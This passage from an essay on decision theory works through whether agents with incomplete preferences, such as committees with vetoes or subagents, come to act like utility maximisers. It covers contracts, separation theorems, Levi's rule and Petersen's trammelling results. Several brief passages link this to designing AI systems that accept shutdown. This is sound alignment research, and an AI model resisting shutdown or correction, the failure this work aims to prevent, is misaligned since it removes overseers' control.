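David refuses a contract that drops both vetoes, because he would lose B three times as often as he would gain it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw. John drops his veto for certain, and a draw made as soon as they sign gives David a one-in-three chance of dropping his. If they start with A, which has a probability of 1/4, they now always end with B. If they start with B, which has a probability of 3/4, they end with A+ a third of the time. B therefore gains and loses the same probability, 1/4, and the net effect is to move that probability from A to A+. Both score A+ one point higher than A, so each gains a quarter of a point on average.

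Other probabilities would work too. If John drops his veto and David drops his with probability q, their expected scores are

David: 3 − 3q/4
John: 1 + 3q/2

David does at least as well as he would with the vetoes if q is at most 2/3, and John does if q is at least 1/6. Both want a contract, but David wants the lowest possible q and John wants the highest.

### From one contract to a utility function

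The same method works whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, as they are with A, A+ and B. B becomes more frequent when John drops his veto and less frequent when David drops his. Suppose that B would become less frequent if both dropped their vetoes, as in the example. Then John drops his for certain, and we adjust the probability that David drops his. If that probability is 0, B is more frequent than it was under the vetoes, and if it is 1, B is less frequent. B's frequency changes continuously in between, so at some probability it is the same as under the vetoes. If B would instead become more frequent without the vetoes, David drops his for certain, and we adjust the probability that John drops his. In both cases, some probability moves from A to A+ and B is as frequent as before.

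This requires both kinds of offer to be possible. If nobody will ever offer A+ for B, David has nothing to give John in return for giving up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover offers with probability zero. Wentworth thinks a weaker result survives, because the members lose nothing by adding a preference that no offer will ever test. But they also gain nothing, so they have no incentive to add it. The exception could matter in practice, because some changes are irreversible and can't be traded back.

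The other half of the proof covers preferences without strong incompleteness. A utility function can represent these by giving one number to each class of options among which the agent has no preference. This works only if an agent that prefers one member of a class to one member of another also prefers every member of the first class to every member of the second. For example, if the agent prefers X to Y and has no preference between X and X′, it must also prefer X′ to Y.

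- It can't lack a preference between X′ and Y as well, because X, Y and X′ would then be strongly incomplete.
- It can't prefer Y to X′, because by transitivity it would then prefer X to X′.

It must therefore prefer X′ to Y, and repeating the argument covers the rest of both classes.

Wentworth and Lorell combine the two halves into an argument about stability. As long as the members' joint preferences are strongly incomplete, some further contract would benefit all of them. So if they reach an arrangement that no contract can improve, their joint preferences are no longer strongly incomplete. A utility function then represents those preferences, and the members act as one utility maximiser.

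The argument doesn't determine which utility function the subagents will end up with. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a bargaining problem and accept that bargaining can break down. They return to the problem in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), which describes an AI system made of subagents that each have a veto. The vetoes don't determine how far the system pursues each subagent's goals, so how to divide bargaining power among them remains an open question.

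### Short-sighted traders who sign far-sighted contracts

The committee members judge each offer only by the topping it would give them, as if there were no later trades, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later trades. Wentworth and Lorell admit this inconsistency. They suggest that the combination makes sense when something else, which might be a designer or natural selection, shapes a trader's preferences in advance.

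Far-sighted members would also value a topping for what they could get in exchange for it. If many vegetarians nearby want to trade sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is valuable to David and John even though neither much likes it. Wentworth and Lorell think most of the argument still works if these trading values replace the original scores. Replacing the scores also deals with the fact that moving from A to A+ changes which trades the committee can make afterwards.

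But trading values change. A mushroom pizza becomes less valuable as the last chance to trade it approaches, or if the members learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract with a fixed ranking of toppings could then force them into bad trades. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members should probably commit instead to a policy that can depend on the time and on new information. A good policy might trade anchovy for mushroom early on and refuse the same trade an hour later, so the members' behaviour needn't fit any single ranking of toppings. The argument would then show, at best, that their behaviour fits a ranking of toppings at particular times, or of whole policies.

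The model also assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no probability acceptable to both of them.

### Planning without a contract

Thornley thinks the argument exposes a fault in the veto rule, not in incomplete preferences. A single agent that scores its options on two scales doesn't have to refuse every swap that lowers one of the scores. It can compare whole sequences of trades, and reject a sequence if another available one does at least as well on both scales and better on one. If the agent has A and knows that swapping to B would lead to A+, it won't keep A. It can do this without a contract and still have a preferential gap between A and B. Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality, from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, has the same effect.

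The example with the random starting point is a harder test of this reply. Suppose one agent has both David's scale and John's, and must choose a plan before it knows whether it will start with A or B.

| Plan | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Swap A for B, but keep B | 3 | 1 |
| Keep A, but swap B for A+ | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Make both swaps | 2.25 | 2.5 |

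None of these plans does better than another on both scales, so an agent with only these plans may refuse both swaps. If it can also randomise, it can copy the contract by always swapping A for B and then swapping B for A+ with probability 1/3. This scores 2.75 and 1.5, which is better on both scales than refusing both swaps, so Thornley's rule now excludes that plan. The other three plans in the table remain acceptable, and the agent has a gap between any two of them. It can therefore get everything the contract offered without first completing its preferences.

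Wentworth replied that agents usually don't know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered that his rule also works with probabilities. Suppose the agent has A and could swap it for B. If it does, someone will offer A+ for B with probability r, and the agent intends to accept. On the pizza scores, taking B is worth

3 − r on the first scale, compared with 1 for keeping A
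1 + 2r on the second scale, compared with 2 for keeping A

If r is at least 1/2, the agent must take B. If r is lower, it has a gap and may do either.

Someone might object that the agent should take B even when r is low. It will end up either with A+, which it prefers to A, or with B, which it doesn't rank below A. But Thornley points out that this way of comparing gambles leads to a cycle. Let A− and B− be slightly worse versions of A and B, and B+ a slightly better version of B. By the same reasoning, the agent should prefer

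- B to a gamble between B− and A+
- that gamble to A
- A to a gamble between A− and B+
- that second gamble to B

An agent that tried to avoid missed gains in this way would have cyclic preferences, which are easier to exploit than gaps.

Thornley concludes that the contract argument faces a dilemma. If an agent foresees its possible trades, it can already avoid dominated plans. If it doesn't, it never learns that B would have led to A+, so missing A+ gives it no reason to change its preferences. The dilemma doesn't cover the case in which a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

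Thornley doubts that completing the agent's preferences always helps even then. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. The agent misses out if it picks A in the first situation or B in the second. If it picks A with probability p, the chance of this is

p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2

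This is the same for every p, so the designer can't reduce it by giving the agent a preference between A and B. But the designer can make other changes. Suppose the agent picks A and B equally often and would refuse both later offers. If the designer makes it accept them, A and B each become less likely by 1/4, and A+ and B+ each become more likely by 1/4. That is an improvement on both scales, and it comes from exchanging vetoes as Wentworth and Lorell propose. So the example doesn't defeat their argument, though it shows that filling one particular gap may achieve nothing.

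Thornley's rule is also less useful to a real group. David can't adopt it for the committee, and as long as each member has a veto and cares only about his own score, they need an agreement to get from A to A+. So whether the contract argument applies to a single agent depends on whether the agent is really made up of parts that can veto its choices. Wentworth's 2019 result shows that a committee could have the same preferences as the agent, but this doesn't settle the question, because two agents with the same preferences can follow different rules of choice.

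### What it takes to keep the deal

David and John's contract also has to survive the draw. There are two possible results:

- David keeps his veto (probability 2/3). They end with B wherever they start, so David scores 3 and John scores 1.
- David drops his veto (probability 1/3). David's expected score is 2.25 and John's is 2.5.

With the original vetoes, David could expect 2.5 and John 1.25. So after the draw, John wishes they had kept the vetoes in the first case, and David does in the second. The contract is worthless if the one who regrets it can back out.

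Courts or reputation can enforce an agreement between two people, but it is less clear what would enforce one between the parts of a single mind. If the agent as a whole can stick to a plan, it can follow Thornley's rule, and its parts don't need a contract. The case for contracts is therefore strongest in the unusual situation where the parts can bind each other but the agent as a whole can't stick to a plan.

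Negotiating is also a burden, and in this example the contract isn't worth signing if that burden exceeds a quarter of a point for either member. A deal is even harder to reach if David and John know only their own scores, because each then has a reason to exaggerate how much he gives up by dropping his veto. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a similar problem, in which a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item and it isn't certain in advance that a sale would benefit them both. They proved that no voluntary procedure can guarantee that the two make every worthwhile sale, unless an outsider subsidises it. Committee members who bargain over vetoes may likewise fail to reach a deal that would have suited them both.

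Wentworth and Lorell see unsigned contracts as a business opportunity, since a third party could arrange them for a share of the gains. That would help if the members hadn't thought of a contract or didn't know how to write one, but it wouldn't remove their reasons to misrepresent what they want.

### The gap that the contract leaves

The contract often leaves the committee's preferences incomplete. John never gives up his veto on swaps from A+ to B, and with probability 2/3 David also keeps his veto on swaps from B to A+. In that case, the committee will trade A for either B or A+, but won't trade B for A+ or A+ for B.

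This can deprive the members of the gain that motivated the contract. Suppose they sign it, start with A and happen to receive both offers in turn. They reach A+ only if David has dropped his veto, which is a third of the time. Otherwise they stop at B, which John likes less than A. Wentworth answers this kind of objection by saying that the contract only has to improve on the vetoes, not be the best one available, since any improvement is enough to show that the vetoes were dominated.

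He and Lorell can also argue that the remaining gap is harmless. The committee now prefers both A+ and B to A, so its preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, and a utility function can give A+ and B the same number. By this standard, even the committee from 2019 already had a utility function, such as one that assigns 0 to the plain pizza, 1 to either single topping, and 2 to the pizza with both toppings.

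As with A and B alone, equal numbers work only until someone adds a slightly better option. Suppose a new pepperoni pizza, A++, has better cheese, and David scores it at 2.1 and John at 3.1. They both prefer it to A+. David still likes B more than either pepperoni pizza, and John still likes B less, so B has a gap with both and the preferences are strongly incomplete again. A slightly better pepperoni pizza would also make the preferences of the committee from 2019 strongly incomplete.

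Wentworth and Lorell note that their utility maximisers are unusual because they may refuse to swap two equally scored options in either direction. They think this makes no practical difference if we assume the agent needs some small gain before it will trade. They are right about a true tie, but not about a gap. David won't give up B for any pepperoni pizza he scores below 3, and A+ would have to improve by a whole point to reach 3.

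Nor can the members solve the problem by keeping the utility function they had and adding A++ to it. If B ties with A+, and A++ is better than A+, then A++ must rank above B. The committee would always swap B for A++. If A++ replaces A+ in the example with the random starting point, David's expected score is

1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 2.1 = 2.325

David gets 2.5 with the vetoes, so he wouldn't agree to this. They could instead use the draw to choose between two complete orderings, both with A at the bottom. The first puts B above every pepperoni pizza, and the second puts every pepperoni pizza above B. If the first has probability 2/3, David expects 2.775 and John expects 1.525, so both gain. Either result leaves no gap. But John would have vetoed the first ordering if it had been certain, and David would have vetoed the second, so they are agreeing to a lottery between two utility functions.

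## Why a plan that wastes nothing fits some complete ordering

David and John sign contracts because their vetoes leave gains unclaimed. A plan that leaves no gain unclaimed, meaning that no available plan dominates it, is usually the best available plan according to some completion of the agent's preferences. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that trade completes preferences. The result requires no exploiter or bargaining, and it applies to a single agent as well as to a committee.

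### Two choices, four plans

Suppose an agent has the two scales from the pizza example and keeps everything it chooses. It chooses first between A+ and B, then between A and B. Its scores add, so taking A+ and then A gives (2, 3) + (1, 2) = (3, 5). As before, w is the weight on the first scale.

| Plan | Total scores | Weighted total | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+, then A | (3, 5) | 5 − 2w | below 1/3 |
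| A+, then B | (5, 4) | 4 + w | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| B, then B | (6, 2) | 2 + 4w | above 2/3 |
| B, then A | (4, 3) | 3 + w | never |

Taking B and then A scores lower on both scales than taking A+ and then B. Each choice in the first plan is permissible alone, because the agent has a gap between B and A+ and another between B and A. The waste appears only when we add up the two choices, which leave the agent with a B and an A instead of a B and an A+.

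The other three plans are undominated, and each matches one of the three completions. An agent with the order A+, A, B takes A+ and then A. With the order A+, B, A, it takes A+ and then B, and with the order B, A+, A, it takes B both times. No completion leads to B and then A, because it would have to rank B at least as high as A+ and A at least as high as B. It would then rank A at least as high as A+, but the agent prefers A+ to A.

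### A line between two sets

The general result requires the available plans to form a *convex* set. This means the agent can also choose between any two plans by a random draw, at any odds, and scores the draw at the average of the two plans' scores, weighted by those odds. Here, one plan dominates another if it scores higher on all of the agent's utility functions. When the set is convex, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions, with no negative weights.

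To prove this for two scales, take any undominated plan X.

1. Plot each available plan as a point, with its first score running across and its second running up. These points form a convex set.
2. The points that score higher than X on both scales fill the quadrant above and to the right of X. The quadrant is also convex, and it contains no available plan, because X is undominated.
3. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them (the *separating hyperplane theorem*). So some line has the quadrant on one side and the available plans on the other. It passes through X, since X is an available plan and also the corner of the quadrant.
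4. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant. Its points therefore all have the same value of w × first score + (1 − w) × second score, for some w from 0 to 1. No available plan lies above the line, so none has a higher weighted total than X.

With more scales, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. In the two-choice example, the mixtures of the four plans form a parallelogram with a corner at (5, 4). A line through that corner touches no other point of the parallelogram if its slope is between −1/2 and −2, which corresponds to weights between 1/3 and 2/3.

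Bewley uses the same step to prove his Theorem 3, with states of the world as the scales and probabilities as the weights. He separates the available plans from everything better under all the agent's probabilities, so the probability he obtains is always one of the agent's own.

The result also holds in reverse, since a plan with the highest weighted total can't score lower than another on every scale. The reverse can fail if we also count a plan as dominated when another ties with it on one scale and beats it on the other. Economists call a plan that isn't dominated in this broader sense *Pareto optimal*. If all the weight is on the first scale, (3, 1) and (3, 2) have the same total, so we may select the worse plan. Strictly positive weights prevent this, but some Pareto optimal plans don't have the highest total under any such weights. For example, suppose the available points fill a circle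 of radius 1 around (0, 0). Then (1, 0) is Pareto optimal because every other point has a lower first score, but with any positive weight on the second scale, a point slightly above it on the circle has a higher total.

Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) show in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that a plan is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives a finite series of rounds, each keeping only the remaining plans with the highest weighted total. Some weights can be zero in earlier rounds, but all must be positive in the last. If the agent has finitely many plans and can mix them, one round with positive weights is enough.

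*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) proves a similar result for agents whose preferences may require infinitely many utility functions. The result applies when the set of functions is compact and each function respects all the agent's strict preferences. The set that Dubra and colleagues derive often lacks one of these properties. Maximising one of its functions may then select a dominated lottery, or an undominated lottery may maximise none of them. The difference arises because each paper uses a different one of Schmeidler's two continuity conditions. Evren requires strict preferences to hold under small changes, while Dubra and colleagues require weak preferences to hold in the limit.

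### Relatives in statistics and ethics

The statistician Abraham Wald reached a version of this result. A statistician has to choose a procedure for turning data into a decision without knowing the true state of the world. Each procedure has an expected loss in each state, which Wald called its risk. A *Bayes* procedure minimises the average risk under some prior probability distribution over the states. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), Wald showed that under weak conditions a statistician can consider only Bayes procedures, because for any other procedure, some Bayes procedure does at least as well in every state.

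Statisticians call results of this kind *complete class theorems*. Some stronger versions imply that every undominated procedure is a Bayes procedure. According to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), these versions require strong assumptions about compactness and continuity. The paper instead allows infinitely small prior probabilities. None of these theorems requires the statistician to believe the prior. Someone could choose a procedure for its simplicity, find that nothing dominates it, and only later work out which prior it fits.

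The economist John Harsanyi used related mathematics in ethics, where the scales are different people's utilities. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) assumes that the preferences of every individual and of society satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) credits him with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, a practice earlier utilitarians had taken for granted.

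Harsanyi's theorem doesn't prove that a group must act on a complete ordering, because completeness is one of the axioms he imposes on society. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop that axiom for both individuals and society and obtain a set of generalised utilitarian rules instead of a single weighted sum. The separation result is more useful for arguing that trade completes preferences, because it derives the weights without assuming that anyone's overall ranking is complete. But it assumes fixed scales, and the weights in a group may shift over time if its members' beliefs differ.

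### More choices, narrower weights

In the two-choice example, taking A+ and then B fits any weight from 1/3 to 2/3. Suppose the agent must also choose between C, which scores (0, 1.5), and D, which scores (1.5, 0). D is better when the weight is above 1/2, and C is better when it is below 1/2. There are now eight plans, and four are undominated.

| Plan | Total scores | Weights it fits |
|---|---|---|
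| A+, A, C | (3, 6.5) | Up to 1/3 |
| A+, B, C | (5, 5.5) | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| A+, B, D | (6.5, 4) | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| B, B, D | (7.5, 2) | 2/3 and above |

Each of the other four plans scores lower on both scales than one of the middle two. For example, choosing A+, A and D yields (4.5, 5), half a point less on each scale than (5, 5.5). The plan falls short because its choices trade one scale against the other at inconsistent rates. Taking A over B fits only weights up to 1/3, and taking D over C fits only weights of at least 1/2.

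More generally, any choice that trades one scale against the other has a cut-off weight, which depends on its rate of exchange. To fit a given weight, a plan must favour the first scale in every choice with a lower cut-off and the second scale in every choice with a higher one. With n choices at different cut-offs, there are 2ⁿ plans, but only n + 1 of them fit some weight. With ten choices, that is 11 plans out of 1,024. If the cut-offs are spaced 0.01 apart from 0 to 1, each plan that fits some weight fits only a range of weights 0.01 wide. An observer who saw such a plan could infer a fairly exact rate of exchange, even though the agent started without one.

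### When the agent can't mix plans

The separation result fails if the agent can't mix its plans. Suppose it must choose among (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3). None of these dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w, (1, 1) has a total of 1, while the other two have totals of 3w and 3(1 − w), one of which is always at least 1.5. So (1, 1) is undominated but isn't best under any weights. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two, it gets (1.5, 1.5) on average, which dominates (1, 1), so the exception disappears.

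The coin helps only if the agent values the draw at its average, which depends on Independence. This is Mira's problem with different numbers. An agent that keeps Negative Dominance but gives up Independence can therefore choose (1, 1) without doing worse by its own standards.

This way out helps much less if the same choice comes up repeatedly and the scores add. Taking (1, 1) twice yields (2, 2), but taking each of the other options once yields (3, 3), so an undominated plan can include (1, 1) at most once, however often the choice comes up. For example, over two rounds, (1, 1) and (3, 0) add up to (4, 1), which is undominated but isn't best under any weights. Over a hundred rounds, at least 99 of the choices in any undominated plan fit a weight of 1/2. This argument involves no lotteries, so an agent that faces many similar choices comes close to fitting a single set of weights even if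 it gives up Independence.

### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi thinks it is irrational to choose an option like (1, 1) even once and without a coin. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, discusses an agent that rules out no probability at all for some hypothesis. It has three options:

| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet for | +$55 | −$45 |
| Bet against | −$45 | +$55 |
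| No bet | $0 | $0 |

If the hypothesis has probability p, betting for it is worth 100p − 45 dollars on average, and betting against it is worth 55 − 100p. The first is positive when p is above 0.45 and the second when p is below 0.55, so at every probability at least one bet is better than not betting. But neither bet is better at all probabilities, so not betting is undominated. Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits only options that are best under at least one probability that the agent hasn't ruled out, so it forbids not betting. The rival rule, which he attributes to Amartya Sen and Peter Walley among others, permits every undominated option.

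Levi objects that the rival rule ignores relevant information. If every payoff from the two bets falls by $10, the agent still can't rank any two of the three options, so the rival rule treats the two cases alike. But when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, not betting is now best, so Levi's rule permits it. He compares choosing an option that isn't best under any of the agent's probabilities to judging something true after ruling it out.

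The dispute also affects what it means to fit a completion. If any complete ordering of the three options counts, every undominated option fits one, because we can put that option at the top. Levi makes this point and replies that such orderings discard the numerical information. An ordering that puts (1, 1) above both (3, 0) and (0, 3) keeps every preference among those three options, but we can't extend it to lotteries without either violating Independence or reversing the preference for the even draw over (1, 1). The separation result is informative because it gives weights that the agent could also apply to other options.

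Walley observed that the two rules agree when the agent can mix its options freely. Levi regards such cases as the exception, pointing out that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. He is right that many choices don't include mixtures, but someone who has a coin and values a random draw at the average value of its possible outcomes can usually create them.

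Levi's rule applies to each choice separately, so an agent can decline each bet when it is offered alone, even though no single probability makes both refusals best. Levi accepts this because choosing an option doesn't commit the agent to the probability under which it is best.

He also allows a second criterion for deciding among the options that pass his test, such as choosing the one with the highest minimum expected value. An agent that uses this criterion might bet for the hypothesis when all three options are available but refuse the same bet when the only alternative is not betting. Each choice is best under some probability, yet the choices together don't fit any complete ordering.

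### What the agent foresees and where it starts

Like Elga, Walley worried about an agent that refuses both bets when they come separately, even though taking both guarantees a gain (here $10). Levi answers that an agent that expects both choices should consider them together and take both bets. This requirement is stricter than the view Elga attributed to him. If the agent doesn't expect the second choice, Levi sees no problem, and if it is unsure, it can include its uncertainty in the calculation.

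The separation result depends on foresight in the same way, because it covers a plan for a whole set of choices. Suppose an inert agent has a B and an A. Someone unexpectedly offers it A+ for the B, and later B for the A. The agent has a gap between the two goods in each trade, so it refuses both offers and keeps (4, 3), which fits no completion. If it had foreseen both offers, it would have accepted them and reached (5, 4).

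Even with foresight, the result never tells us which completion an agent will fit. Suppose three inert agents have the same preferences and foresee the same two choices, but start with different things:

- One starts with A+ and A, which total (3, 5). It doesn't prefer any other plan, so it stays there and fits weights up to 1/3.
- Another starts with B and A, which total (4, 3). The only plan it prefers is (5, 4), so it moves there and fits weights from 1/3 to 2/3.
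- The last starts with two Bs, which total (6, 2). It stays there and fits weights of 2/3 and above.

The agents' weights differ only because their starting points differ. If we estimated a rate of exchange from one agent's choices, we couldn't use it to predict what another agent would do, or what the same agent would have done from a different starting point.

### Fitting a completion and having one

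An agent with a weight of 0.5 chooses (5, 4) because that plan has the highest weighted total, and choosing (3, 5) would be a mistake. An agent with gaps may choose (5, 4) by tossing a coin. We can then find weights that fit its plan, but they played no part in the choice, and the agent would have made no mistake if the toss had led it to choose (3, 5). *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* makes a similar point about beliefs. A set of probabilities can make a choice rationally permissible, but the set alone doesn't explain how an agent comes to have a definite preference for that choice.

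The small-improvement test distinguishes the two agents before they settle on a plan. At a weight of 0.5, (3, 5) and (6, 2) both have a weighted total of 4, so the first agent is indifferent between them. If both scores of (3, 5) rise by 0.1, the first agent prefers the improved plan, (3.1, 5.1), to (6, 2). The agent with gaps still can't rank these two plans.

The agent with gaps could adopt a different plan at the start without losing anything, but it can't change its weights much between choices that it foresees. Suppose it knows in advance that it will face the same two choices today and tomorrow. If it takes A+ and A today and two Bs tomorrow, it gets (3, 5) + (6, 2) = (9, 7). Taking A+ and B on both days would give it (10, 8). Each day's choices fit a completion, but the agent loses a point on each scale by switching from one completion to the other.

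Whether such an agent has a complete ordering depends on what we mean by preference. For an economist who defines preference by actual choice, an agent whose choices all fit one narrow range of weights has very nearly completed its preferences. Gustafsson treats preferences as dispositions, and on that view the agent still has a gap between A+ and B. His view describes the agent more accurately because it also covers what the agent would have done with other options or from another starting point. The choice-based definition is often good enough for predicting what a far-sighted agent will do next, once we have seen many of the choices in its plan.

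## Whether repeated choice closes the gaps

Each choice in a far-sighted agent's plan narrows the range of weights that fit the plan. A single trade can have a similar effect on an agent that follows Thornley's or Petersen's rule. Once the agent has given up A+ for B, it must refuse A. From then on it acts as if it preferred B to A, even though it has a gap between them. If every trade closes a gap in this way, an agent that avoids all losses might eventually act on a complete ordering.

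Petersen calls it *trammelling* when repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options. An option is *permissible* if the agent's preferences and its rule of choice allow it, whether or not the agent takes it. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argues that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows what it might be offered, and that it is limited when offers come as a surprise.

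More generally, avoiding losses may not be enough to produce an ordering. *On money pumps* shows that behaviour can be both invulnerable to money pumps and maximally opportunist, as the paper defines these terms, while violating every standard consistency assumption. Deriving an ordering from maximal opportunism requires two further conditions.

### What the agent may do and what it does

Petersen and Eric Chen's answer for foreseen choices uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory and the choices the agent actually makes. An agent with a gap between A and B may take either, and taking A once doesn't make A mandatory the next time.

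The two-trade pump is a harder case. Once the agent has given up A+, only one strict completion fits what it has done (B over A+ over A), so we can predict that it will end with B. Petersen replies that his rule excluded A from the start, and that the agent is just following one of the two permissible plans.

He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we know which one it will reach, but not because it ranks that one higher.

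No single completion of the agent's preferences correctly describes everything it may do. In the two-choice example, where the agent keeps everything it takes, three plans are undominated. A weight of 1/3 makes two of them equally good and rules out the plan of taking two Bs. A weight of 2/3 instead rules out the plan of taking A+ and A. No weight permits all three plans, so every completion wrongly rules out at least one plan the agent may follow.

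Petersen calls this part of his case a conceptual argument, not a formal result. The argument is convincing about what the agent prefers, but it doesn't settle how much of a gap an observer could detect once the agent has chosen a plan.

### Offers that the agent never imagined

The argument doesn't cover an offer that the agent hadn't considered. Two agents might each give up A+ for B and then be offered A. One knew from the start that this might happen, so it ruled out A when it made its plan. The other thought B was final. It chose first between A+ and B and then between A and B, but it never considered all three together.

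Petersen extends his rule to the second agent by adding the new options to the decision tree as the agent originally saw it. The agent's choice must be permissible both in its new situation and in this larger tree. The agent therefore never takes an option when it knew it could have had a better one, so it must refuse A. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, because the agent will now reliably choose B over an option it can't rank against B.

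The larger tree doesn't include what the agent would have found on the branches it didn't take. If the agent takes A over B and then learns that B would have led to A+, the rule doesn't count this as a mistake, and an agent indifferent between A and B could have made the same choice.

Three of Petersen's propositions set limits on trammelling by surprise. None of them covers chance events, which he leaves for later work.

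- *Proposition 7.* If a surprise brings no new outcomes, choices that were open stay open. For example, an agent that took A over B, thinking the choice was final, may discover that it can still swap A for B. It may do so or not. An option that was permissible in a larger set is still permissible in a smaller one.
- *Proposition 8.* Suppose the agent has a gap between every two of the available options and prefers nothing else to any of them. Then all of them remain permissible, whatever surprises came before. "Nothing else" covers every option the agent has preferences about, including ones it will never be offered.
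- *Proposition 9.* Suppose we can sort the options into *comparability classes*, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class and no two options in different classes. Then there are at least as many options between which choice is sure to stay open as there are classes.

The options in Proposition 9 consist of the best one from each class. In the pizza example, A+ and A form one class and B forms another. So the choice between A+ and B stays open, even though the choice between A and B can close.

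Propositions 8 and 9 also require transitive preferences. Suppose an agent prefers X to Z and Z to Y, but has no preference between X and Y. Suzumura consistency allows these preferences. The agent takes Y over X, and then Z unexpectedly becomes available. The agent would rather have Z than Y, but it would rather have X, which it turned down, than Z. Every completion ranks X above Y, so an agent with complete preferences would have taken X.

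### Gaps that a large improvement would close

Proposition 9 assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can rank X against Y, and Y against Z, it can also rank X against Z. This assumption fails if the pizza example also includes an option that scores (4, 4). The agent prefers that option to both A, which scores (1, 2), and B, which scores (3, 1), but it still can't rank A against B. The options therefore no longer divide into comparability classes.

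Most everyday gaps have this problem. Someone who can't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would probably take the egg if it came with a million dollars. She can then rank the egg with the money against either item alone, but she still can't rank the egg against the album. Any gap that a large enough improvement to one option would close breaks the assumption in the same way. Proposition 9 therefore applies only to agents for whom no amount of money or anything else would settle the choice.

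Proposition 8 doesn't need the assumption, but it guarantees less here. If (4, 4) is the best option, the proposition guarantees nothing about A, A+ and B, because the agent prefers (4, 4) to all three. If there are also options that score (6, 0) and (0, 6), it guarantees that the choices among these two and (4, 4) stay open. If adding a dollar could make every option slightly better, no option meets the proposition's condition, so it guarantees nothing.

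The gaps may survive even without a guarantee. The agent has to refuse an option only if it has passed up something better, and it would never knowingly pass up (4, 4) for A or B. It might pass up (4, 4) for (6, 0), and it would then have to refuse all later offers of A, A+ and B. Each option the agent turns down rules out everything worse on both scales, so the agent becomes harder to satisfy as surprise offers accumulate. But its history never determines how it should choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6), so it can keep trading indefinitely without acquiring a complete ordering.

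In the cases so far, each new option replaces the last one. If the agent keeps everything it takes, an unforeseen choice may not close even the gap between A and B. Suppose the agent takes B over A+, thinking this is its only choice, and is then offered a choice between A and a second B. It will end with (4, 3) or (6, 2). Neither is worse than the (2, 3) it would have got from A+ alone, so Petersen's extended rule permits both. If it had foreseen the second choice, it would have ruled out (4, 3), because taking A+ and then B yields (5, 4). So repeated choice closes the gap here only if the agent foresees the later choice.

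### Did the agent complete its preferences at the start?

Wentworth thinks that Petersen's results are about what the agent is permitted to do, when what matters is what it does, because he wants to know whether gaps could make an AI system accept being shut down. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start, then behaves as if it had a completion that fits that plan. Petersen can say that nobody knew beforehand which completion this would be. But by the same reasoning, someone could admit that an agent's preferences become complete over time and still deny that this is trammelling, on the grounds that nobody can predict which completion will result. In Wentworth's view, the rule only moves trammelling to the moment when the agent chooses its plan.

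Petersen replies that the agent doesn't have complete preferences even at that moment. Suppose it can have A, A+ or B, and it takes B. If it gets the same three options again, it may take A+, so we can't conclude that it prefers B to A+. We can't treat it as indifferent either, because it may still take A+ when it could have B+, a slightly better version of B. Petersen thinks this matters because we infer preferences to predict behaviour, and either inference would lead to false predictions.

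Wentworth then reframed his question as whether trammelling makes an agent's *revealed preferences* complete. These are the preferences we would infer from its choices, and they may differ from those it starts with, since it also has a rule of choice. Petersen pointed out that a few choices seldom reveal much. An agent's choice between two gambles depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences, so an observer who knows neither can't infer both from that choice alone. Wentworth agreed that this is usually so, but thought that the right offers could still reveal a gap. An agent would reveal one if it never paid to swap between two kinds of option, in either direction, but did pay for improvements within each kind.

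Wentworth and Petersen also disagreed about commitments. Wentworth suspected that if subagents would trade their vetoes, a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would commit itself to act the same way. Petersen asked for an example in which the agent prefers the commitment to what it would have done under his rule. No such example exists when the agent foresees its options, because the rule already has it follow an undominated plan. Another critic answered that the plan is undominated only because it already includes the trades that the subagents would have agreed to. Petersen replied that the agent may always take one option, always take the other or switch between them, which doesn't look like a negotiated division.

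The results on undominated plans support both sides. The agent's plan usually fits some completion of its preferences, as Wentworth expects, but another agent with the same preferences may follow a plan that fits a different completion. In an August 2026 discussion of Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that being able to represent an agent's behaviour with complete preferences doesn't settle whether the agent should have such preferences when it compares its options.

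Petersen continues this work in *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* and lists the paper as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. Its abstract on PhilPeople describes a possible conflict between Aumann's rejection of completeness and the demand that an agent choose consistently over time. The paper characterises the most permissive choice rule of a certain kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

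### Reaching A+ by way of B

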